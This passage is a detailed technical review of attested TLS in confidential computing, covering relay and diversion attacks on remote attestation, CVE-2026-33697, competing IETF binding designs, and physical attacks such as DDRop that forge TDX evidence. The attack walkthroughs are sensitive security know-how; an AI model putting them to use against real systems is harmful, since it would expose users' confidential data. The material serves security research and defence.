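Both sides compute the early exporter from the ClientHello alone. The ClientHello contains the client's key share, so evidence over the early exporter covers the client's half of the key exchange but not the server's. According to the draft, relay attacks work against all seven values. Miladinovic and colleagues had earlier reported that none of the values reached even G1, which disagrees with this table for values 3, 5 and 7. In both accounts, Cocos AI's own choice, value 6, meets none of the goals.

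The order of the TLS messages makes G3 hard to reach during the handshake. The application key depends on a hash of all messages through the server's Finished, including the Certificate message that carries the evidence. To reach G3, the guest would therefore have to include in its evidence a value that depends on that same evidence. Sardar and colleagues conclude that G3 may be out of reach for intra-handshake attestation without further assumptions.

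Attacks that defeat the same goals in this table can differ in difficulty. Values 1 and 6 have identical results, but an attacker needs no key from the guest to relay evidence over value 1 and needs a stolen private key to relay evidence over value 6. The property also fails with no attacker present if an RA-TLS server presents the same certificate on two ordinary connections, because one piece of evidence then goes with two different secrets.

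Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp messages in TEEs. In April, *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) put Meta's design under value 1 and noted that the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed it extensively, though without formal methods. A later version of the September draft by Sardar and colleagues puts Meta's updated specification under value 6 and still calls it vulnerable. If that reading of the specification is right, an attacker who once had only to forward a nonce now has to steal a key. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on physical attacks against TEEs, treats this as the important distinction, describing constructions that bind only a nonce as weak and those that bind the server certificate as robust.

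### Two secrets or one?

Gu and colleagues approach the problem from the attacker's resources. They ask what is sufficient to make a client accept a substitute endpoint and send it a readable request, while the genuine service supplies the answer. Their model has three resources:

- **Service credential (T):** whatever satisfies the client's check of the server's identity, such as the private key of the company's certificate. Where a client accepts any self-signed certificate, anyone can make one.
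- **Accepted environment (R):** access to a live TEE whose evidence satisfies the client's policy. Some policies accept any genuine TEE with the right software, while others also require the provider's authorisation. R₀ stands for ordinary equipment with no attestation at all.
- **Receiving state (B):** a copy of the secret inside the genuine guest that the evidence endorses and that lets its holder receive requests.

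Either of two combinations is enough:

`T ∧ R ⇒ successful substitution`

`T ∧ R₀ ∧ B ⇒ successful substitution`

On the first path, the attacker uses a live TEE that the client accepts, as in diversion to another accepted TEE. The attacker must also have a way to extract the plaintext, for instance by putting an ordinary computer in front of a TEE that performs the attested steps on request. On the second path, the attacker copies the guest's secret and runs the endpoint on ordinary hardware, as in the relay with a stolen certificate key. Diversion with forged evidence is outside the model, because Gu and colleagues assume that nobody can forge evidence the client would accept.

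The second path should require an attacker to steal both the credential and the receiving state. In RA-TLS with a certificate from a certification authority, the same private key is both, because it proves the server's name and is also the key that the evidence endorses. Gu and colleagues write this overlap as `T ⇒ B`, which reduces the second path to `T ∧ R₀`.

Suppose the operator of inference.example keeps the certificate key in a Kubernetes Secret and loads it into the guest, which then obtains evidence over the key's hash. An administrator who can read the Secret can impersonate inference.example and use the guest's evidence without breaking into the guest. If the guest had generated a separate key for attestation, the administrator could still impersonate inference.example but could not use the guest's evidence.

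| Design | Secret that the attacker must copy | Does the service credential supply it? | How long the binding lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-signed RA-TLS | TLS certificate key | There is no separate credential | Until the guest renews the key |
| RA-TLS with a certification authority | TLS certificate key | Yes | As long as the key stays in use |
| The application's TLS inside a separate RA-TLS tunnel | Tunnel's certificate key | No | Until the tunnel renews the key |
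| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Node's request-decryption key | No | Until the node renews the key |
| Evidence over the current key share | Secret behind that key share | No | One connection |

A certification authority's signature adds a name to RA-TLS but no second secret. The tunnel arrangement, which the open-source gateway TNG offers, adds a second secret, so the attacker would also have to get through the application's own TLS connection inside the tunnel.

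Gu and colleagues ask for a limit on how long an attested key stays usable, but say the right lifetime need not be a single session. This is weaker than the three goals of Sardar and colleagues, under which any attested key that outlives a connection fails. A design with independent keys and a short renewal period could therefore meet Gu and colleagues' requirement and still fail every test in the ProVerif study.

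### From disclosure to redesign

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet disclosed the relay problem privately on 7 October 2025, and the vendor acknowledged it on 14 December. The researchers informed the IETF on 11 January 2026. Cocos AI announced the problem on 27 February and published an advisory on 23 March with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. CVE-2026-33697 followed on 26 March with a score of 7.5, and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published a matching entry the same day.

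*CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. It describes the weakness as architectural and says it remained after a complete rewrite of the attested TLS code in version 0.7.0. No patch was available when the entry appeared. The entry recommended current firmware, strict attestation policies and, where possible, mutual attested TLS with certificates from a certification authority, but said these measures reduce the risk without eliminating it.

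Cocos AI replaced the design in version 0.9.0. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, explain that the client now sends its nonce after the TLS handshake has finished, and the guest computes the report data as

`Hash(public key || TLS-Exporter(label, nonce))`

Because the exported value is specific to one connection, the stolen certificate key alone no longer helps an attacker. Oina and Miladinovic claim this achieves G2. Their company had earlier planned to check any new mechanism with ProVerif or a similar tool before deployment, but they report no such analysis in their post.

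Privasys, another developer of RA-TLS software, acknowledged on 9 and 10 July that the CVE also applied to its versions of two TLS libraries, one for Rust and one for Go. On 3 September it published five advisories, each scored 7.4, covering the two libraries, two operating systems for guests and enclaves, and the client code that verifies evidence. According to their titles, evidence in Privasys's challenge mode, in which the client supplies a nonce, was not bound to the TLS session. A day later, Privasys archived the old method in both libraries and moved to attestation after the handshake. It added two more advisories on 6 September, one for diversion (7.4) and one for a gap between the time of checking and the time of use (6.3).

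Edgeless Systems published an advisory about a relay attack for its Contrast platform in July. The five advisories from 3 September describe one design flaw in five components, so the number of advisories overstates the number of separate mistakes.

### How hard is the certificate key to steal?

Vendors do not dispute that the flaw exists. Miladinovic and colleagues concede that the old Cocos AI protocol depended entirely on the certificate key staying inside the TEE. They add that exploiting this would require a sophisticated attacker who could both defeat the TEE's memory isolation and intercept the connection. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, writes for Anjuna, a confidential-computing vendor, that the fault lies in one way of binding attestation to a connection and not in the hardware. Van Lare also says that Anjuna's product already avoids the flaw, so this is partly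 a sales argument. Both ProVerif studies still support placing the fault in the binding, since they assume that the hardware measures software correctly. SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, a summary of a report in The Register, went further and presented diversion as a possible fundamental flaw in the technology.

The CVE text says that an attacker must first extract the key and names three ways to do so: physical access to the server, transient-execution attacks (which exploit instructions that a processor runs speculatively), and side channels (which reveal secrets through timing or similar effects). The last two do not necessarily require physical access, so the CVE is compatible with the claim in *Intra-handshake.fail* (Sardar, 2026) that the attack needs none. That claim conflicts with *TEE Anchor*, which states that, under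 its assumptions about the software and hardware, a leak of the certificate key requires a physical attack.

The larger disagreement is about whether an attacker can obtain the key while the TEE's isolation remains intact. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet say this can happen if someone supplies the key to the guest from outside or a bug in the guest's code reveals it. The September draft adds that the key could be predictable because of poor randomness, a cloned or rolled-back random-number generator, or faulty firmware.

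A key supplied from outside the TEE is the most persuasive of these cases, because the attacker can steal it before it enters. This case does not apply to the old Cocos AI design, where the guest made each key itself. Bugs are a realistic danger for any server. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL library, let remote attackers read parts of a server's memory, and processor isolation would not have stopped the server from sending those bytes out. Using a new key for each connection makes such a leak much harder to exploit, since the attacker must get the right key within one handshake.

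Poor randomness removes that protection, because an attacker who can predict keys does not have to wait for one to leak. According to the draft, an OpenSSL build option can seed its generator from the kind of instruction that the AMD Zen 5 flaw affects. But the draft's table of key sources lists the same software generator for both the certificate key and the secret behind the key share. If that generator is predictable throughout, the attacker can also compute the connection's keys, and tying evidence to the connection does not help. Tying them does help if the randomness was poor only when the guest created its certificate key, for instance just after boot.

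Severity scores do not support Sardar and colleagues' conclusion that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. They compare the CVE's 7.5 with the scores of hardware flaws such as TDXdown (2.5) and BadRAM (5.3), but Intel and AMD scored those flaws in their own hardware. The CVE also describes what happens after an attacker already has a key, while some hardware flaws concern how an attacker might get one.

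An attacker who can read the guest's memory at will doesn't need a relay, because the prompts are in that memory too. The lack of a link between the evidence and the connection matters most when an attacker has the certificate key and nothing else from the guest. If an operator loads an existing certificate key into a confidential pod, that attacker could be anyone with access to the place where the key was stored.

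## How can evidence be tied to one particular connection?

If the guest's evidence depends on the key share that the guest generated for one connection, someone who has stolen the certificate key cannot use that evidence on another connection. Timing partly determines whether the evidence can depend on the key share.

### Before, during or after the handshake

Sardar (2026), in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*, classifies attested TLS by the moment at which the hardware signs the evidence.

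| When the hardware signs | What the report data can cover | Freshness | Round trips | Changes to TLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake, as in RA-TLS | The certificate key | As old as the certificate | None extra | None |
| During the handshake | The certificate key, a client nonce, both key shares and, with access to the TLS library's internals, the shared secret | Signed for this connection | None extra, but the handshake waits for the hardware | At least a new extension |
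| After the handshake | The certificate key, a client nonce and an exported value that depends on the whole handshake | Signed on request, as often as the client asks | At least one extra before the first prompt | None to the handshake |

RA-TLS evidence is created before the connection, so it cannot contain anything about that connection. Yaroslav Rosomakho, who co-chairs the IETF's working group on attested TLS, still considers it useful because it needs no change to TLS or the application and servers can cache it. Rosomakho adds that a short validity period and a trustworthy clock may be enough in some deployments. Sardar objects that the clock is untrusted in confidential computing, so the hardware could have signed the evidence at any earlier time.

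Signing for every connection takes time. Sardar quotes measurements by Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems, whose Contrast platform attests during the handshake. Over a local connection, the median time from the first TCP packet to the arrival of the evidence was 140 milliseconds on SEV-SNP and 1,020 on TDX. Appraising the TDX evidence took another 340. Rudy concluded that saving a round trip is a poor design goal when attestation takes so long. Rosomakho answered that the value of saving one depends on the distance. An intercontinental round trip of 100 milliseconds adds about 70% to the SEV-SNP figure but only about 7% to the TDX total of 1,360.

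### TLS+RA: evidence over the shared secret

Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues presented TLS+RA at the USENIX ATC conference in 2025. It keeps the ordinary certificate check and ties the evidence to the Diffie-Hellman secret of the current handshake, as Gu and colleagues describe it:

1. The client and the guest exchange key shares, and both compute g^(xy).
2. The guest derives a binding value from that secret and the context of the handshake, and the hardware signs evidence over it.
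3. The client derives the same value from its own copy of the secret and compares the two.

In a relay attack, the agent and the guest hold different secrets, so the guest's evidence fails the agent's comparison. Stealing the certificate key doesn't help the attacker, who would still need y.

TLS libraries normally don't expose the shared secret, so TLS+RA needs a modified library. Gu and colleagues also list TLS+RA among the designs that require changes to the application.

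### Exported Authenticators: evidence after the handshake

RFC 9261, an IETF standard from 2022, defines Exported Authenticators, which let either end of an open TLS connection ask the other for further proof of identity. The other end replies with Certificate, CertificateVerify and Finished, the same three messages that authenticate a server during the handshake. The application sends them over the encrypted connection, so the handshake is unchanged.

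Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, add evidence to this reply. For inference.example, the exchange would run as follows:

1. The agent's client completes an ordinary handshake and checks the certificate and the name.
2. The client sends an authenticator request with a nonce in a field called `certificate_request_context`. If a separate verifier appraises the evidence, the nonce comes from the verifier.
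3. The guest computes an exported value from the connection and the nonce, and hashes it with the public key of the certificate it is about to send:

`exported_value = TLS-Exporter("Attestation", certificate_request_context, 32)`

`binding value = Hash(public_key || exported_value)`

4. The hardware signs evidence over the binding value, and the guest puts the evidence in an extension of the new Certificate message.
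5. The guest signs CertificateVerify and adds Finished, a message authentication code whose key also comes from the exporter.
6. The client checks all three messages, recomputes the binding value and appraises the evidence. Then it sends the prompt.

Cocos AI's redesigned protocol uses nearly the same formula. In a March 2026 presentation of the draft, Sardar and colleagues derive separate exported values for the evidence, the signature and the message authentication code, so a reply made for another connection would fail all three checks.

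RFC 9261 leaves each application to define how the request and reply are sent. *Application-Layer Transport for Exported Authenticators and Attestation* (Reddy and Tschofenig, 2026) proposes a common format. In its simplest version, Shim Mode, the server first lists the kinds of evidence it can provide. The client picks one and can send its authenticator request immediately afterwards, and the server replies with the evidence. The client's prompt therefore has to wait two more round trips than in ordinary TLS, where the client can send it together with its own Finished message.

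The security argument for this design is incomplete. The link between exporters and the connection is well studied, but the July version of the draft by Sardar and colleagues describes the formal analysis of the attestation part as work in progress.

### TLSLatch: evidence over the server's key share

Gu and colleagues published TLSLatch in September 2026 for services whose owners do not want to change the application, the TLS library or the certificate. It consists of two programs outside the TLS library, an observer in the guest and a gate on the client's machine.

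1. The gate lets the client's ClientHello through.
2. The guest's TLS server answers with its key share Y. The observer sees ServerHello leave, works out which local network socket sent it, and records the share against that connection.
3. The rest of the server's handshake messages reach the client's TLS library, which checks the certificate as usual.
4. The gate holds everything the client tries to send next, including its Finished message and any waiting prompt.
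5. Meanwhile the observer confirms that the recorded connection is still active and requests evidence over

`b = H(Encode(server role, group, Y))`

where the group is the Diffie-Hellman group that the two sides agreed on.

6. The gate computes b from the ServerHello that arrived on its own connection and checks the evidence against it. If they match, it releases the held data, and later traffic on that connection bypasses it. If not, it drops the data and, on Linux, leaves the destination blocked.

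The role label matters when both ends attest. Evidence about a client's share X uses the label "client", so nobody can present it as evidence about a server's share.

### Does the binding value need to contain a secret?

Sardar and colleagues attribute relay attacks to evidence that does not depend on the application traffic secrets, which encrypt the prompt. TLSLatch's binding value does not depend on any secret, so anyone watching the network can see Y and compute b. Gu and colleagues nonetheless conclude that an attacker would need more than a stolen certificate key to carry out a relay attack against TLSLatch.

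The two positions are easier to reconcile if we consider what a relay attacker knows. The attacker is one end of the agent's connection, so it can compute the connection's shared secret and all of its exported values. If the guest signs any 64 bytes a caller sends, the attacker can compute the binding value the agent expects, submit it to the guest and receive matching evidence. This works whether the value comes from an exporter or from a public key share.

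Both designs therefore depend on the guest not signing a value from someone else's connection. Sardar and colleagues require that the measurements cover the TLS software, including the code for the post-handshake exchange, and that only signed code can trigger evidence generation. TLSLatch's observer enforces the same restriction by endorsing only shares it detected leaving a local socket.

With the restriction in place, a thief with the certificate key can try two things against TLSLatch. If the thief generates a new share Y′, the guest will not sign evidence for it because the guest has no connection that uses Y′. If the thief forwards the guest's real share Y, the evidence is valid, but without y the thief cannot compute g^(xy), the secret needed to forge the server's Finished message or decrypt the prompt. The thief can only pass the whole handshake through unchanged, and then the prompt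 reaches the guest encrypted.

None of the seven binding values that failed in the earlier ProVerif study included the server's key share. Their failure is therefore not evidence against TLSLatch, although nobody has published a machine-checked analysis of TLSLatch either. Gu and colleagues give a written proof that rests on four assumptions:

- A1: Nobody can forge evidence, or find two different inputs that hash to the same binding value.
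- A2: The observer endorses a share only if the guest's own TLS server generated it and is using it. The server makes a fresh secret for each connection, and neither that secret nor the keys derived from it leave the guest. The attacker also has no other accepted guest that would reveal the request.
- A3: The gate compares the evidence with the share from its own connection, and releases data only if both the evidence and the ordinary TLS checks pass.
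- A4: TLS keeps the request confidential when the key-share secrets stay private, even if the certificate key has leaked.

The proof is short. If the gate released a request, A3 means that it had accepted evidence matching the share on that connection. By A1, an approved observer produced the evidence. By A2, the observer would only have endorsed a share that the guest made. The share on the agent's connection is therefore the guest's, and A4 protects the request. For a random request that is ℓ bits long, the attacker's chance of success is at most

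`2^(−ℓ) + negl(λ)`

The first term is the chance of guessing the request, and the second is a quantity that becomes negligible as the keys grow longer.

The argument depends mostly on A2, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that watching packets cannot fully establish it. The observer can identify which socket sent a share but not where the share's secret was generated. If the guest contained a program that forwarded raw TCP traffic from an outside TLS server, the share would leave through a local socket while its secret stayed outside. The client has to rule this out by limiting its reference values to software that ends TLS inside the guest.

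Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, also build their binding value from public data. Their proposal, known as early attestation, sends evidence during the handshake. The guest first hashes the complete ClientHello and ServerHello, which contain both key shares and both sides' random values, and then adds the certificate's public key:

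`base = HKDF-Expand-Label(0, "attestation base", Hash(ClientHello...ServerHello), length)`

`binder = HKDF-Expand-Label(base, "attestation", Hash(server public key), length)`

They argue that this resists relays as well as an exported value does, because each side contributes fresh material and neither can choose the result alone. In their threat model, a compromised host that runs the TLS software outside the TEE might ask the TEE to sign a binder for it, so they have the TEE check that the public key in the binder matches the private key it holds. That check would not stop someone who has stolen the private key, because the thief's handshake uses the same public key. The guest must also take the hash of the two messages from its own connection, which it can do in a confidential pod because the TLS server runs inside the guest.

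### What connection-specific evidence costs

Gu and colleagues ran their server in a guest on a physical Hygon machine, using Hygon's CSV technology. The Linux client ran in a second CSV guest, and the Windows and macOS clients ran on ordinary computers. Every test connection made a full handshake.

For 1 KB requests, TLSLatch took 6.09 milliseconds on Linux, 13.04 on Windows and 10.53 on macOS, which was 2.89 to 5.84 milliseconds more than plain TLS. It took 56.9% to 65.5% less time than sending the application's TLS connection through a second, attested tunnel. At 64 MB, TLSLatch took 82.4% less time on Linux, 53.0% less on Windows and 43.8% less on macOS than the method of Alibaba Cloud's confidential inference service, which encrypts each request again under an application key. Its overhead over plain TLS at that size was at most 4.6%, because the gate stops handling the traffic once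 it has accepted the connection.

Alibaba's method was faster for small requests because it reused an application key it had already set up. A client that sends many short prompts to one service might therefore prefer it for speed. Some of the gap at 64 MB comes from Alibaba's implementation, which converts the encrypted data to Base64, a text encoding that makes it a third larger.

TLS+RA and TLSLatch took almost the same time. A 1 KB request took 6.10 milliseconds under TLS+RA on Linux when only the server attested. Gu and colleagues ran TLS+RA themselves, with its attestation code adapted to Hygon hardware.

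| Measurement on Linux | Plain TLS | TLS+RA | TLSLatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 KB each way, both ends attest (ms) | 2.19 | 10.33 | 8.88 |
| 64 MB each way, both ends attest (ms) | 193.56 | 206.05 | 207.93 |
| Requests per second, 64 at a time, server attests | about 3,075 | 290.65 | 271.34 |
| Time within which 95% of those finished (ms) | 35.55 | 223.19 | 248.17 |

The drop in throughput is much more serious than the delay to a single request. Producing one piece of evidence took 3.369 milliseconds on average, so a guest working on one piece at a time can produce about 297 a second, close to the limit that both designs reached. Other hardware may be much slower. COCOON reports roughly 50 milliseconds for a TDX quote, which would limit a guest to 20 new connections a second. A client can reduce the effect by sending many requests over each connection.

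When Gu and colleagues increased the round-trip time from 0.3 to 100 milliseconds, the time TLSLatch added to a 1 KB request stayed between 3.74 and 4.00 milliseconds, because TLSLatch collects evidence during the handshake.

### The dispute over a standard

The IETF created the SEAT working group to standardise attested TLS. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, restricts the protocol to TLS 1.3 and its datagram version. The group may define extensions and use exporters, but may not add, remove or change TLS messages or alter the key schedule, the steps by which TLS derives its keys. The protocol must allow fresh evidence for each connection, keep ordinary server authentication, and not weaken the security or privacy of TLS.

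Sheffer, Mihalcea, Fossati and Reddy are co-authors of both competing proposals. One proposal, early attestation, places everything in the TLS library. Sheffer and colleagues argue that widely shared TLS code tends to be more secure than application code, that applications would need at most some configuration, and that each side knows what it is talking to as soon as the connection opens.

Sardar argues for attestation only after the handshake, because long connections need repeated checks after it anyway and a second mechanism inside the handshake would only add complexity. A post-handshake protocol could also run over other secure channels that offer exporters. Rudy's experience with Contrast supports part of this argument. Appraisal during the handshake often involves remote calls and runs into timeouts, and a TLS alert has too little room to explain why an appraisal failed. Reddy and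 Tschofenig's format has seven error codes, including separate ones for an unreachable attestation service and for evidence that violates the client's policy.

Sardar also says that evidence signed during the handshake cannot cover changing state such as a trained model's weights. This is true of anything that changes later, but the evidence can cover the weights if the server loads and measures its model before clients connect.

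Evidence sent during the handshake also discloses details such as firmware versions to any client that connects. A server that sends evidence after the handshake can require the client to authenticate first. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge the exposure and suggest sending a verifier's signed result instead, which can be limited to selected facts. The timing matters less for a public inference service whose customers have no TLS certificates, because the server would have to show its evidence to unauthenticated clients either way.

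Existing deployments do not settle the matter either. Sardar points out that the prominent products that attest during the handshake are vulnerable to relays, but the known failures involved binding values that omitted the server's key share. Sardar also lists Google's STET encryption tool as a production system that attests after the handshake. Reddy and Tschofenig note that STET supports neither attestation by the server nor repeated attestation, so it provides little evidence about a client checking a remote pod.

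The working group has moved slowly. According to the minutes of its November 2025 meeting in the IETF's *SEAT* (2025), area director Paul Wouters said that no approach was excluded. Only 10 of 27 poll respondents had read the post-handshake draft, and the chairs moved the question of adopting it to the mailing list.

The first version of early attestation, published in January 2026, used a new handshake message, and the group's charter forbids new handshake messages. By March the drafters had replaced the message with an extension, and Sheffer asked the group to adopt the draft. The IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* minutes record Sardar's objection that the draft still modified the key schedule, because an input defined as a secret in TLS remains part of the schedule even when its value is constant. The chairs wanted the group to adopt a use-case document before any solution.

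Later versions derive the binder from a string of zeros, separately from every TLS key. This appears to satisfy the charter's wording, because it doesn't change any key that TLS uses. But Sheffer and colleagues say their security claims still need formal validation.

In July, *SEAT Architecture*, by Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, proposed a shared security argument for the group's protocol work. The argument is based on a binding value specific to the session and separate binders for each direction. As of 20 September 2026, IETF records listed the use-cases document as the group's only adopted draft. Early attestation (version 07) and the post-handshake proposal (version 04) were still individual submissions.

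### Resumed sessions and repeated attestation

Sardar and colleagues ban session resumption and early data on any connection that requires attestation. The server must not issue session tickets, and the client must discard any it receives and must not offer early data. They saw a risk that an application would use a resumed session before its attestation had finished.

Gu and colleagues likewise limit their proof to full handshakes with resumption and early data disabled. To support resumption, they would have to show that the secret behind the resumed session belongs to an accepted guest, and limit how long that secret stays valid. Early data would need a separate rule for releasing a request before any server share exists. Version 06 of early attestation has no rule for either, although the first version required rejecting resumption where policy demanded a new attestation.

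Even on a properly attested connection, the evidence describes the guest at the moment of signing. TLSLatch applies the original decision to later requests, even after TLS key updates, which replace the traffic keys without a new handshake. A client that wants newer evidence has to reconnect. Early attestation has the same limitation for servers, because TLS has no standard way for a server to authenticate again on an open connection. Sheffer and colleagues list possible additions to TLS that would allow this. Until the group chooses one, they suggest opening a new attested connection before closing the old one to avoid interrupting service.

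Post-handshake attestation handles this more easily. The client sends another authenticator request with a new nonce, and the guest produces new evidence on the same connection. Jonathan Hoyland, who has formally analysed Exported Authenticators, warned the working group that successive authenticators are not tied to each other. Each shows that its attester shares state with the TLS endpoint, but together they do not prove that the same device produced both. Sardar expected runtime measurements to solve this problem. But replicas can have identical measurements, so a client that needs to tell them apart would need evidence that identifies the individual guest.

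### Holding back the prompt

In November 2025, Wouters asked the working group what would stop an application from using an open TLS session before attestation succeeded. With early attestation, the TLS library can prevent this by aborting the handshake if the evidence fails verification, so the application never gets a usable connection.

After an ordinary handshake, the library treats the connection as ready. Sardar and colleagues require attestation to finish before any application data flows, but another component has to enforce that rule. Rosomakho proposed a separate layer between TLS and the application to enforce it. Shim Mode follows that proposal and requires both sides to complete the attestation exchange before the first application message. A client that requires attestation must also close the connection if the server does not begin with its list of supported evidence. Otherwise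 an attacker could bypass the check by posing as a server that does not support attestation.

Shim Mode does not support repeated attestation. Reddy and Tschofenig's HTTP version does, but it runs the attestation exchange on its own stream, so other requests on the connection can proceed at the same time. The application decides whether a prompt waits for the evidence, so an agent's client that uses the HTTP version needs its own rule to hold all prompts until the first appraisal has succeeded.

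TLSLatch enforces the delay in the client's operating system, where a mistake in the application cannot bypass it. But an unmodified application will not detect that the gate is missing or switched off, and would make an ordinary TLS connection and send the prompt.

Gu and colleagues also offer a batch mode without the gate. The client and the guest record their connections, and the guest periodically produces one piece of evidence for all of them. Throughput reached 94.1% of plain TLS with 64 requests at a time. With a report every five seconds, the oldest connection in each batch waited 4.37 to 4.74 seconds on average for confirmation. By then the agent in the inference.example case would already have sent its medical records, and if the check failed, the customer could only learn afterwards that someone else might have read them.

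## Does it matter which physical machine produced the evidence?

Tying evidence to a connection helps only if the evidence is true. The written proof for TLSLatch assumes that nobody can forge evidence and that the attacker has no accepted guest that would reveal the request. Both assumptions can fail if the attacker owns a server with the right kind of processor and can attach equipment to it.

A verifier usually checks that the processor is genuine, that its firmware is recent and that the measurements match, but not where the processor is. Flashbots, a research organisation that works on blockchain infrastructure, points out that evidence looks the same from a large cloud data centre and from a garage. A client that accepts any genuine chip therefore depends on the physical security of every such chip. An attacker who wants to divert the agent's connections can buy a server and tamper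 with it, without needing access to the company's well-guarded ones.

### What the physical attacks achieve

TEE.fail, an attack that researchers disclosed in 2025, uses an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot, to record encrypted memory traffic. Current server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. An attacker can work out secrets from patterns in the ciphertext. On Intel's SGX and TDX, the attestation key is also in main memory, as *TEE Anchor* explains. The attacker can extract it and then sign any evidence on any computer.

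An attacker who cannot obtain the attestation key can still run the genuine guest image on their own server, let it produce valid evidence, and read the guest's private TLS key from memory.

Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that the attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel and that the attack takes about three minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a blockchain research forum, gives 15 minutes and a cost of $1,000. By either estimate, the attack is only a small obstacle for someone who owns the server.

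De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, forged evidence on Intel TDX without extracting a key. Their interposer makes the memory discard selected writes, and the processor then reads old data as if it were new. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker controls the host and starts a guest containing any software they choose.
2. The host adds a page to the guest's protected page tables, which determine the physical memory that the guest can reach. Intel's trusted firmware tries to fill the page with empty entries.
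3. The interposer causes a transmission error and suppresses the alert, so the write never happens. The page still holds old ciphertext that the attacker prepared, and it decrypts to page-table entries of the attacker's choice.
4. Through those entries, the guest overwrites the record of its own launch measurement with the measurement of an approved guest.
5. The guest requests evidence and receives a valid report containing the false measurement.

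The rogue guest fills in the report data itself, so it can include the caller's nonce, an exported value or the key share of the connection it is serving. TDX's runtime registers don't expose the rogue guest either, because software in the guest extends them and can record the same values an honest guest would.

The parts cost $159 per interposer when De Meulemeester and colleagues built ten, excluding development and assembly. The attacker needs one brief visit to install the device, plus control of the hypervisor and the BIOS. The rest of the attack happens in software. TDX's stronger memory-integrity mode does not prevent this forgery. The researchers also used DDRop against guests on AMD SEV-SNP, but they report forged evidence only for TDX.

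### The flaw in Contrast

In Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a central component called the Coordinator attests the pods, and the customer attests the Coordinator with a command-line tool. Versions before 1.16.0 have a vulnerability, CVE-2026-100835. According to OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), those versions accepted any valid attestation report with the expected firmware patch levels and software measurements, regardless of which machine had produced it.

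To impersonate the Coordinator or a pod, an attacker had to intercept traffic between the tool and the Coordinator, or between the Coordinator and a component it was attesting. The attacker also needed physical control of one TEE machine, located anywhere, to forge reports or extract secrets. The entry calls this a relay attack, but it is closer to diversion with forged evidence, since the customer's own machines need not be involved.

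The entry is dated 27 September 2026 and has a score of 7.4 out of 10, which counts as high, but a severity label of "critical". It probably describes the same flaw as the advisory Edgeless Systems published on 29 July. Sardar and colleagues list that advisory with the same score and credit Sardar with the finding.

Contrast 1.16 lets customers restrict which machines they accept. Edgeless Systems' *The manifest* describes two lists in the deployment's configuration file, `AllowedChipIDs` for AMD processors and `AllowedPIIDs` for Intel platforms. If a list is empty or missing, Contrast accepts every chip of that kind, so upgrading without filling in the lists adds no protection.

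Sardar and colleagues wrote in September that Contrast remained vulnerable. They object to the binding value, which the lists do not change. According to *Attested TLS*, in Edgeless Systems' documentation for version 1.15, the attesting side creates a new certificate key for each connection and puts a hash of the public key and the caller's nonce in the report data. The hash includes neither a key share nor an exported value. If the certificate key leaks, an attacker can relay the genuine pod's evidence, which will contain an approved chip identifier because it came from an approved machine.

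The ProVerif study of relay attacks started from a protocol that already made diversion impossible, so a chip list would not change its result. Contrast's short-lived keys make the attack difficult in practice. Edgeless Systems and its critics describe different weaknesses, and chip lists address only one.

### Lists of approved chips

Sardar's IETF guidelines attribute diversion to evidence that lacks a unique hardware identifier. Current TEEs supply identifiers, but a verifier needs an expected value to compare them with. Intel includes two, the PPID and the PIID, in the certificate for a machine's attestation key. AMD puts a `CHIP_ID` in the attestation report, and Arm CCA has an equivalent in its platform token.

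An attacker who has stolen an Intel attestation key can't change the identifiers in Intel's certificate. On AMD, an attacker with the signing key could write another machine's identifier into a forged report, so the verifier should also check which chip AMD's certificate assigns that key to.

Edgeless Systems tells customers to read the identifiers while physically at the machine. An attacker may redirect a request sent over the network to their own machine, and the customer would then approve the attacker's chip. On AMD, one command prints the identifier. On Intel, the customer runs a retrieval tool, uses its output to request a certificate from Intel, checks that certificate against Intel's root and extracts the PIID from it.

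Checking against a list of known machine identifiers suits a company that owns its servers or can send someone to inspect them. A public cloud's customers usually can't do that, and an agent calling inference.example has even less access to the hardware. The agent's client would have to get the list from the company over an authenticated channel and trust whoever recorded the identifiers. The client would also need an updated list whenever the company replaced a server, or it would reject legitimate pods.

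A published list shows how many machines the company uses, and changes to it show when machines are added or removed. Even without a list, two services that send evidence with the same identifier reveal that they share a machine.

*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek et al., 2025) considers having an outside party certify a machine's location and check the hardware for tampering. Intrusion detection would then reveal later physical access. The paper cites Apple as an example. The customer would have to trust the inspector instead of visiting the machine themselves.

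### Endorsement by the organisation that houses the machine

*TEE Anchor*, by Ao Sakurai of the Japanese company Acompany, replaces the list with certificates. The organisation that manages a machine runs its own certification authority and enrols the machine once:

1. An administrator takes the chip identifier from the machine's evidence or from the chip maker's certificate, after checking the signatures back to the chip maker's root.
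2. The organisation issues a certificate containing the identifier and the type of TEE.
3. It publishes the certificate chain, and revokes the machine's certificate if it sells the machine or suspects a compromise.

A verifier first appraises the evidence as usual. It then checks the organisation's certificate and compares the chip identifier in the certificate with the one in the evidence. An attacker can copy the public certificate of a well-guarded machine, but it won't match evidence from the attacker's own machine. The certificates are based on chip identifiers rather than attestation keys because the keys change with every firmware security update, and the organisation would have to issue new certificates each time.

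The extra check took 5.2 milliseconds on TDX and 5.5 on SGX. Sakurai tested the Arm version with an emulator because no production hardware was available.

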